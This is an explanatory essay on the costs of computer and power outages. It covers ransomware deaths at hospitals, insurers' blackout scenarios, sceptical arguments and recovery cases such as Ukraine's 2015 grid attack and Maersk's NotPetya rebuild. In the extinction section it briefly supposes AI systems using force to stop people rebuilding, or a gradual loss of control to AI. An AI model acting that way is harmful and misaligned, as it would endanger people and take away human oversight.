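Losing computers can be dangerous even when the electricity stays on. *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, examines 74 ransomware attacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. It uses insurance claims from Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

The economists compared patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients who had gone home or died during the previous five weeks. People with long stays tend to be sicker, so the two groups would differ even without an attack. To allow for this, they subtracted the same difference at hospitals in the same state that had not been attacked. They left out nearby hospitals, which might have been busy with diverted patients. Neprash told Tradeoffs (2023) that attacks were useful to study because hospitals couldn't predict them and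 adjust in advance.

By this measure, attacks raised the share of patients who died in hospital by 0.77 percentage points, an increase of 21 percent, or about one more death for every 130 patients. If attacks had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. A second comparison, with hospitals attacked later, gave an increase of 36 percent. In the 31 attacks that visibly disrupted care, the increase was between 36 and 55 percent.

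*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) is the final version, published in an economics journal. Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), gives the increase as 34 to 38 percent. The absolute number of deaths was small. In 2023, the three economists estimated that the attacks had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in six years.

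In the working paper, deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital did not clearly rise, which fits awkwardly with the other results. Perhaps some patients died in hospital who would otherwise have died soon after going home, or perhaps the effect was too small to detect among all the later deaths. The attacks probably killed people, but the 34 to 38 percent figure shouldn't be read as the increase in a patient's overall risk of dying.

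Neighbouring hospitals limited the harm. The attacked hospitals treated 17 to 25 percent fewer patients in the first week, and others nearby made up for nearly all of the drop in emergency patients, without a measurable rise in deaths. The attacked hospitals returned to normal volumes within about three weeks. Britain's health service showed a similar pattern after the WannaCry ransomware spread in 2017. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6 percent fewer admissions at infected hospitals but no significant change in activity across all hospitals. Neither study shows how many patients would die if an attack disabled every hospital in a region.

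### Insurers' scenarios

Insurers have no data on larger disasters, so they model them. Lloyd’s (2015), the London insurance market, worked with the University of Cambridge on a scenario called *Business Blackout*, in which hackers damage 50 generators (PropertyCasualty360, 2015) and cut power to 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington, D.C. The estimated loss to the economy is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. The scenario also includes a rise in deaths, but no estimate of how many.

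Lloyd's *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015) estimates the lost electricity by assuming that, without the blackout, every generator in the region would have run at peak output for 30 days, producing 136.8 terawatt-hours (TWh). In the mildest version of the scenario, 18.5 TWh of this is lost, and in the most extreme, 67.7 TWh. Real demand falls at night, so the assumption probably exaggerates the loss.

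Each lost TWh costs about $13 billion in the mildest version and $15 billion in the most extreme, so the modelled damage grows only slightly faster than the loss of electricity. That growth rate could be about right for lost sales, but it would be too low if a longer outage exhausted the region's diesel and shut down water plants and hospitals that had kept running until then.

The claim about how often such an outage might happen is weaker. Lloyd's placed this kind of event "well within" the one-in-200-year standard for events that insurers must be able to survive. The appendix also includes an analysis of 1,102 American outages between 2002 and 2014, but some of the records can't be right. One thunderstorm appears in them as cutting off 330 gigawatts, although the whole area in the scenario used only 194 at its peak. These records are the basis for the appendix's estimate that an outage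 losing 89 TWh of electricity should occur once a century, which would make even the most extreme version of the scenario look fairly ordinary.

In October 2023 Lloyd's published a larger scenario, also with Cambridge, in which an attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. This figure is a weighted average of three versions, which range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. The average is less than 1 percent of world output over those five years, but the loss would not fall evenly, and a shop that can't take payments for a month might close for good.

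Modellers choose the disaster before they estimate its damage, as the scriptwriters of official exercises do, so such figures are not forecasts. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Lloyd’s Business Blackout* (2015) calls the attack improbable but technically possible. If the attack had a one in 200 chance of happening each year, a loss of $243 billion would average about $1.2 billion a year. Lloyd's has a commercial interest in the subject because its members sell insurance against cyberattacks.

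At the death rate of New York's 2003 blackout, a two-day blackout affecting 93 million people would cause about 1,000 extra deaths. At Puerto Rico's rate, a blackout lasting several months would cause about 84,000. These estimates are rough, and weather, road damage and outside help would change both a great deal, but the gap between them gives some idea of how much duration could matter.

### The sceptics

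Perrow, known for his theory that accidents are normal in complex systems, argued in 2008 that software failures had not yet been catastrophic. He cited a Canadian study that found 347 failures affecting critical infrastructure worldwide between 1994 and 2005, most of them unintentional. The failures grounded flights, closed offices and disrupted banks, but released no toxic or explosive substances and caused few deaths.

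One reason was slack. When the New York controllers lost their telephone lines in 1991, pilots switched to other frequencies and landed elsewhere. Perrow thought managers were removing this slack by building integrated systems, whose parts are all closely connected, instead of modular ones, where a fault tends to stay in one part. The US veterans' health service had a decentralised records system that kept working after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The service then began to centralise it, and in August 2007 a single failure took down the system at 17 medical facilities for a day.

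Perrow guessed that a software failure might kill 1,000 people or more within five or ten years, but eighteen years later no single failure is known to have done so. The closest case may be the faulty flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. His explanation of what causes such failures has held up better than his prediction. CrowdStrike's file crashed whole machines because the company's software ran in the core of Windows, and many AWS services failed in 2025 because they shared one database. He had less evidence for blaming Microsoft in particular. The research he relied on could not cover the core of Windows, and he admitted that he couldn't prove the connection.

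Lawson (2011), in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, assumed for the sake of argument that hackers could disable a country's infrastructure, and asked whether society would then collapse. Between the world wars, military planners had expected bombing to cause panic and paralysis in cities that depended on electricity and railways. When the bombing came, it caused terrible suffering but little chaos. Within a day of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, survivors had restored some electric power, and employees of the city's 12 banks had gathered in one branch and begun to make payments.

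Decades of research on disasters have consistently found that panic is rare, looting is unusual, and survivors do much of the rescuing. During the 2003 blackout, New Yorkers directed traffic at junctions where the lights had failed. Lawson worried that officials who expect panic will centralise control and get in the way of people who are already coping.

This is convincing about behaviour but less so about deaths. Lawson wrote that "few if any" people died because of the 2003 blackout, but a year later Anderson and Bell published their estimate of 90 deaths. People who stay calm can still die if their oxygen machines stop. Sensible behaviour can also make a shortage worse, as it did when drivers emptied filling stations in 2021. Hiroshima and New York could get help from places that still had power, but a blackout across a whole continent would leave far fewer such places.

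The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, an article he expanded into a book in 2013, that no cyberattack had been an act of war. Following the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, he said that an act of war has to be violent, serve as a means to an end and have a political purpose. He classed politically motivated cyberattacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, which are much older than computers and often replace violence.

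Rid's argument is useful against politicians who compare a flood of web traffic to a nuclear strike, but it concerns what to call an attack, not how much harm the attack does. If the ransomware study is right, his observation that no cyberattack had killed anyone has become harder to defend. Those deaths still wouldn't amount to war in his sense, because the criminals wanted money.

The events of 2025 and 2026 weaken some of this scepticism. After the Iberian study, it is harder to dismiss even a short blackout as an inconvenience. The damage to data centres in the Gulf undermines the assumption that engineers can always restore a service within days, since AWS still could not recover some customers' data six months later. AI agents now do part of the work of an attack, so attackers need fewer skilled people, which eases one limit in Maschmeyer's subversive trilemma.

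Events so far have not contradicted the sceptics' central claims. Large outages have not led to social collapse, and none of the AI-assisted attacks reported in late 2026 is known to have caused mass deaths. Even in the Gulf, the lasting damage came from drones and missiles, as Rid might have expected. But the blackout in Spain and Portugal ended within a day, too soon to show how people behave after food and medicine run out.

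### From an outage to extinction

Some predictions are much more severe. In 2008 a US congressman asked about a claim, taken from a novel, that a nationwide loss of power could kill 90 percent of Americans within a year. William Graham, who chaired a commission on electromagnetic pulse attacks, thought the figure was in the right range. He reasoned that without its infrastructure the country could support perhaps 30 million people in a mainly rural economy. His estimate was a rough historical comparison rather than a model, and it barely accounts for repairs, rationing or food from abroad.

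David Denkenberger is an engineer who studies how to feed people after global disasters. In 2024 Jessica Mörsdorf, Denkenberger and colleagues made a more careful estimate of how far harvests of maize, rice, soya and wheat would fall if the whole world lost its electricity and industry. They estimated a fall of 15 to 37 percent in the first year, while farmers used up stocks of fertiliser, pesticide and fuel, and of 35 to 48 percent after that.

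Such a loss need not starve half the world, because people directly eat only about 55 percent of the calories in the crops they grow. Most of the rest feeds animals, and some becomes fuel. A 35 percent fall in harvests would still leave more calories than people now eat directly, while a 48 percent fall would leave slightly less. Denkenberger and others had earlier proposed further measures, such as planting more land, wasting less food and fertilising fields with wood ash.

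These calculations show that enough food might exist, but not that it would reach everyone. Grain would have to be transported to cities despite fuel shortages, and farmers would have to supply it without working banks to handle payment. Governments might also restrict food exports. Hundreds of millions of people could die even if the world had nearly enough food.

Human extinction would require much more than a long outage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that widespread infrastructure failure isn't enough to show that humanity would go extinct, because people live in many different places, their dependence on infrastructure varies, and some could adapt even if present institutions disappeared. The world had about a billion people in 1800, before power grids existed, and roughly 700 million people still live without electricity. Many of those 700 million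 rely on imported food or medicine and would suffer too, but they would not all die.

Sienicki and Sienicki separate extinction from two other permanent losses. Civilisation could collapse and never recover its essential capacities, or people could survive but permanently lose control over their future. They write the risk that passes through a catastrophe as

*p* × (1 − *Q*),

where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes once it has happened. They don't estimate either number. As an illustration, if *p* is 5 percent and *Q* is 99 percent, the risk is 0.05 percent. If *Q* is only 80 percent, it rises to 1 percent. Research on outages mostly helps to estimate *p*, while the outcome also depends heavily on *Q*, about which there is very little evidence.

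The formula leaves out routes that don't involve a catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of control to AI systems. A slow recovery also doesn't prove that a collapse is permanent. A country that still had no national grid after 20 years might rebuild one in the next 20.

An outage could still contribute to extinction if something else prevented recovery. Governments that mistook an accidental outage for an attack might start a nuclear war, or AI systems might use force to stop people from rebuilding. In either case, anyone predicting extinction would have to explain why nobody survived the war or escaped the AI systems, and the loss of electricity would be only a small part of that explanation.

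## How a society keeps working when its computers stop

A long outage does most of its harm after batteries, diesel and medicine run out, so people have some time to prevent that harm. They can do the computers' work another way, stop systems from failing together, contain the failures that do happen, and repair the damage before reserves are gone. Nearly all of this depends on how they prepared before the outage.

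### Ukraine, 2015: switching the power on by hand

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company saw their mouse pointers move by themselves and switch off substations. Hackers had broken into three regional companies and opened the circuit breakers at more than 50 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). To obstruct the repair, they also ruined the devices that carried operators' commands to the substations, erased hard drives, and scheduled the backup power for some data centres and telephones to switch off.

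The companies sent engineers in trucks to close the breakers by hand, and everyone had power again within about six hours. SANS, an American security training company, reports that one of the three companies reconnected its 80,000 customers by 6:56 p.m., less than three and a half hours after the intrusion began.

The engineers could do this because the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls and the crews knew where to go, as E&E News reported. They had probably had practice, since ageing equipment and severe weather caused other outages, which Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) contrasts with this one. The companies had automated enough for an attacker to open the breakers remotely but hadn't removed the manual controls, which nobody seems to have kept as a defence against hackers.

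The engineers were also lucky that the attack did little damage to the grid itself. They only had to reconnect customers to a national grid that was still running. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the outage as small by national standards. Even so, staff were still operating the substations by hand more than two months later.

Manual repair gets much harder as the affected area grows. If 20 crews can each restore one substation an hour, including the drive, they need two and a half hours for 50 substations but 25 hours for 500. By then, the batteries that run the substations' own equipment may be flat. SANS warned that companies with more automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems manually.

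The US energy regulator, FERC (2017), asked eight electricity organisations whether they could restart after a blackout without their control computers. All eight said they could, though more slowly and with more people in the field. They also expected to depend much more on telephones, and worried that mobile networks would be overloaded. FERC had picked organisations it considered competent and relied on documents, visits and interviews, so its findings are weak evidence about an average company.

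Ukraine's experience helped to inspire a US bill to study how "retro" technology could isolate the most important grid controls, according to the Office of Senator King's *Senate Passes King Bill Protecting Energy Grid from Cyber Attacks*. Cris Thomas, a security strategist quoted by E&E News, called pursuing manual operation at the expense of modern defences "a step backward". His objection is reasonable if both are funded from the same budget, but better defences don't help once an attacker has got past them. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine’s Electric Grid* reports that some observers partly credit manual skills for the Ukrainian grid's later resilience against cyberattacks.

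### What a drill has to test

Skills fade and forms disappear, so a fallback described in a manual may not work in practice. A drill should show whether today's staff can do the job without the computer, how much they can do in a day, and how many days they can keep going.

University Hospital Ulm in Germany spent eight months preparing for a drill in May 2022. Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) report in *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* that at the start only one of 60 units had a written plan for a computer outage, and that by the drill 87 percent had one. They expected departments' output to fall to between a third and a quarter of normal. The blood bank, which still worked mostly on paper, did best.

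Pfenninger and colleagues thought the preparation had helped more than the drill. The preparation also showed that the building's heating and other services had a separate control system that would survive an attack, but that the hospital planned to move it onto the main network, which would remove this fallback.

The Ulm drill simulated 72 hours in three, so it couldn't show how tired staff would be on the third day. Most tests also involve far less work than a real outage. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a planned 90-minute shutdown in the middle of the night at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. Staff put 22 orders through the emergency system. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* describes a drill with seven simulated patients, designed for a setting with about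 3,500 outpatient visits a day.

A small test can make an inadequate fallback look like a success. Suppose a pharmacy normally fills 400 prescriptions a day, and in an hour-long drill its staff fill 20 by hand without a mistake. At that rate they would fill 160 in an eight-hour day. If 200 of each day's prescriptions are urgent, 40 of those would go unfilled every day even if staff worked on nothing else.

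In October 2021, ransomware locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed hospital in Israel. Staff wrote orders by hand, carried blood samples to the laboratory and photographed scans with their phones. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) compares the following weeks with the same period in 2019. Operations fell from an average of 243 a week to 143, and bed occupancy from 83 to 64 percent. Heart catheterisations stayed at about 27 a week, and births showed no clear change. The hospital had postponed operations that could wait, which is consistent with this pattern, though the pandemic may account for some of the difference.

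Engineers call it graceful degradation when a system that can't do everything drops its least important work first and keeps the rest going. At Hillel Yaffe, people had to make those choices under pressure, and ambulances took milder cases elsewhere. A hospital that has ranked its work in advance can start cutting back sooner. *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity* describes how chaotic a failure can be without that preparation. Clinicians who had switched to paper at night during earlier failures recalled a lack of leadership and clear procedures.

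Paper can work well for simpler tasks. After a cyberattack in July 2025, a psychiatric hospital in Oberhausen, Germany, prescribed on paper for two weekends. Eberlein, Manaridou and colleagues reviewed the records of 250 inpatients and found two minor errors (*Prescription Errors in a German Psychiatry Institution following a Cyber Attack*, 2026). This was a short test, though, and an intensive care unit changes its patients' drugs much more often.

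Hospitals cannot give some treatments without working computers. In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies and identified cancer patients as one of the groups at risk, partly because attacks can stop radiotherapy machines. Patients with strokes or major injuries are also at risk because even short delays can determine their outcome. For many of these patients, the only fallback is another hospital with room for them.

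### When everyone switches to the second provider

*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* describes how an attack on one hospital group disrupted neighbouring hospitals as patients moved to them. AI services have the same problem. Suppose two equal services each run at 60 percent of capacity. If one fails and all its customers switch to the other, demand on the remaining service rises to 120 percent of its capacity. It has to turn away at least one request in six, and more if rejected customers keep retrying.

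For any one of *n* equal services to fail safely, the normal load on each must be no more than

(*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

of its capacity. That is 50 percent for two services, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five, the same limit as in the five-line power grid. Running two services at 50 percent means paying for twice the computers that customers need on an ordinary day, and no provider wants its most expensive chips to sit idle.

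A company that only has an account with a second provider can pass every test of switching and still fail to switch in a real outage, because many other companies will be switching at the same time and the provider may not have enough capacity. The company could instead pay for guaranteed capacity. It could also send, say, 10 percent of its work to the second provider every day. This would confirm that the connection, permissions and instructions work, but its demand there would still jump tenfold in an outage.

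A second provider doesn't help if it fails at the same time as the first, as ChatGPT and Claude did on 3 September 2026. For work that can't wait, a company may do better with a smaller model on its own machines, or with people who can handle the most urgent cases. Either would be slower, but the company wouldn't have to compete with others for a rival provider's capacity.

Providers can help by deciding whom to serve first. If an outage leaves a provider able to handle only five requests in six, it should probably delay someone's holiday plans before it delays a hospital's drug orders. Before the outage begins, the provider needs a way to tell which requests come from hospitals.

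### Updates in stages

A supplier can avoid breaking every customer's system at once by sending an update to a few customers first and continuing only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1 percent of the machines that crashed in July 2024, and stopped when those crashed, it would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

Cloudflare adopted this approach for configuration changes after two outages in late 2025. In the second, on 5 December, its network failed to serve 28 percent of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). A change meant to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in other companies' software caused the outage. Cloudflare had promised safer handling of configuration files after the November outage, but a system for staging all such changes could take months to build,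 according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

Cloudflare announced in May 2026 that it had finished the work. Most configuration changes now spread gradually, and software reverses them if it detects a problem. In one system, free customers get changes first, so they bear more of the risk. A server that receives a file it can't read keeps using the last good one. If it has none, it either lets traffic through without the usual check or blocks it, whichever would do less harm.

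Letting traffic through when a security check fails keeps websites online, but someone who can break the check might then get past it. Cloudflare says the new system would have prevented both outages. This is plausible because both faults caused obvious errors within minutes, but no one outside the company has confirmed it.

Releasing updates in stages is much less useful against faults that take time to appear. A program that fails only on 1 January will pass a test in June, and an AI model that makes bad decisions only during a fuel shortage will pass a test when there is no shortage. Staging can also be dangerous if attackers are already exploiting a flaw, because the other customers stay exposed while the supplier tests the correction on a few.

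### Maersk, 2017: one surviving copy

Cloudflare's engineers had also discovered that they needed the company's own products to reach the tools for repairing its services. They built other routes into 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026. The shipping company Maersk had made no such preparations when the data-wiping malware NotPetya reached it in June 2017 through a computer in Odessa.

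NotPetya spread through Maersk's worldwide network and paralysed 17 of its 76 port terminals. Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021) explain in *NotPetya* that Maersk had backups for most of its individual servers but not for its domain controllers, about 150 machines that recorded who was allowed to use which system. Each controller held a copy of the others' records, so Maersk had assumed it could restore any one of them from the rest, but NotPetya wiped all the controllers connected to the network at once.

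One controller survived because a power cut had taken its office offline. Steinberg and colleagues place it in Ghana. Adam Banks, who led Maersk's response, told a conference that it was in Lagos, Nigeria, where the power had been off for 48 hours (Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025)). Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports that Andy Powell, a security chief at Maersk, also named Lagos, so Lagos seems more likely. Staff flew the controller's hard drive to Britain and used it to rebuild the network. Banks thought this saved up to four weeks.

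After the NotPetya infection, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, thought this would normally take six months, according to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*. Meanwhile, employees kept paper records and took orders through WhatsApp and private Gmail accounts. Snabe claimed that volume fell by only 20 percent and that staff handled the remaining volume manually (Ti Insight). That is impressive if true, though ships already at sea would have kept sailing. Full recovery took two to three months. Snabe put the cost at $250 million to $300 million, and Banks later put it at $700 million.

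Maersk recovered partly because it had resources that most companies lack. It brought in about 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM, and some of its mainframes and other systems had escaped infection. The company had planned to divide its network into separate parts, which might have contained NotPetya. The plan never went ahead, partly because it didn't count towards the bonuses of the executives responsible.

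The power cut was lucky, but perhaps less so than it sounds. If each of the 150 controllers was offline for two days a year at random, there was a 56 percent chance that at least one was offline at any given moment. With more reliable controllers, each offline for four hours a year, the chance would have been 7 percent, and Maersk would probably have lost every copy.

An offline backup is a copy of data that is kept disconnected so that an intruder can't reach it. An intruder was able to reach Change Healthcare's backups. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which had no copy elsewhere.

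Restoring from a weekly offline copy can lose up to a week's work, and a copy made after an intruder got in may contain the intruder's software. Hillel Yaffe therefore built a new network, scanned the old data before loading it, and brought systems back in stages. The laboratory's system returned in the first week after the attack, medical images in the second, patient records in the fourth and email in the eighth.

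### Restarting a grid from nothing

Restarting a power grid is harder than reloading data because most power stations need electricity to start. In *Written Testimony*, Galloway (2018) defines black start as returning energy to the grid after a system-wide blackout.

Restarting a power grid after a blackout begins with a few generators that can start without the grid, often hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel engines. Operators use one to power a line to a larger station so that it can start too. They connect customers in small groups, keeping supply and demand balanced, until part of the grid is running as an island. Then they match the timing of neighbouring islands and join them. After the April 2025 blackout, Portugal restarted its grid from two such plants, one hydroelectric and one gas-fired.

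Reconnecting customers too fast after a blackout can cause another one. Suppose an isolated section of the grid can generate 100 megawatts, and operators want to reconnect two districts that normally use 40 megawatts each. After hours without electricity, the refrigerators and heaters in a district all switch on at once, so each district might draw 80 megawatts. Connecting both together would then raise demand to 160 megawatts and overload the section, and operators would have to start again.

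Participants in FERC's study said that after a cyberattack they might keep the islands separate until they knew the attackers were gone, so that a second attack could not black out the whole area again. E-ISAC and SANS recommend also preparing a "cyber blackstart", the ability to rebuild essential control computers from empty machines.

### What governments require

The European Union's NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health and transport. These organisations must manage backups, plan for recovery, check their suppliers' security, and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident. Governments had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, but many were late. Germany's law took effect in December 2025 and Sweden's in January 2026. The European Commission proposed amendments to simplify the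 directive that same January.

DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, has applied since January 2025. It requires banks and insurers to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to have a plan for leaving any that supports a critical function. In November 2025, regulators used these registers to name 19 suppliers as critical, which brought them under direct European supervision. The list included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In 1979, Sweden's SÅRK committee wanted a similar picture of who relied on what.

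There is little evidence yet that either law shortens outages. DORA was already in force when AWS failed in October 2025, but a plan for moving to another supplier over several months would not have helped in an outage that lasted less than a day. The registers may be more useful, because they at least let regulators see which failures would hit many banks at once.

Nordic governments pay more attention to what people can do without the network. Since October 2024, Norway has required most shops to accept cash. Sweden's central bank set a target of 1 July 2026 for letting people buy essentials such as food and medicine by card while the network is down. Sweden and Norway advise households to keep a week's supplies, while Denmark and Finland advise three days. Finland also requires companies to hold several months' stock of many medicines.

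Cash helped during the Iberian blackout, when many card terminals stopped working, but only in shops that stayed open. Households that store food also help those that don't, because relief workers have fewer people to feed. If relief workers can feed 200,000 of a region's million people, food stored in four out of five homes would feed the rest for as long as it lasted. But governments can only advise people to store food, and a family that struggles to pay for this week's meals can't easily buy extra.

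Estonia protects its records by keeping copies abroad. Under a 2017 agreement, it stores essential databases, such as its population and land registers, in a data centre in Luxembourg that has protections similar to an embassy's. Estonia has never had to govern from these copies, so the best evidence on whether this works comes from Ukraine. Ukrainian law kept most government data inside the country until parliament changed it a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Officials then hurriedly moved important data to servers abroad, with a lot of foreign help, and public services continued after a missile hit a government data centre.

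### Who pays for the fallback

Most fallbacks are a nuisance on ordinary days. Cash has to be counted and guarded, paper records get lost, and spare computers cost money while they sit idle.

Suppose a delivery company spends $2 million a year on staff and equipment that would let it work without its computers. Without this fallback, a long outage would cost the company $30 million. Such an outage happens once in 20 years on average, so the average loss would be $1.5 million a year, and the company would save $500,000 a year by dropping the fallback. But the outage would also cost its customers $40 million, or $2 million a year on average. The fallback therefore prevents $3.5 million a year in total losses, which makes it worth keeping for the company and its customers combined, though not for the company alone.

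The company also has a 60 percent chance of getting through any ten years without such an outage. In that time it can undercut a more careful competitor, perhaps until the competitor closes or drops its own fallback. Customers could pay extra for the careful company, but they can't easily tell which company that is. The National Research Council described the same problem for secure software in 1991.

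If every company must keep a fallback, none can gain an advantage by dropping it. Public money can also remove that advantage by covering the expense of the fallback. Grid operators already pay some power stations to stay ready to restart the grid after a total blackout, which is called a black start. Neither approach makes sense for a service whose loss for a month would only annoy people, because waiting for the repair is cheaper. The money should go first to services whose loss can kill people within hours or days, such as power, water and emergency care.

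Regulators would also have to check that they were getting what they had paid for or required. A company can satisfy an inspector with a cupboard full of paper forms, so a better test would be to have its staff work a full day with the computers switched off.
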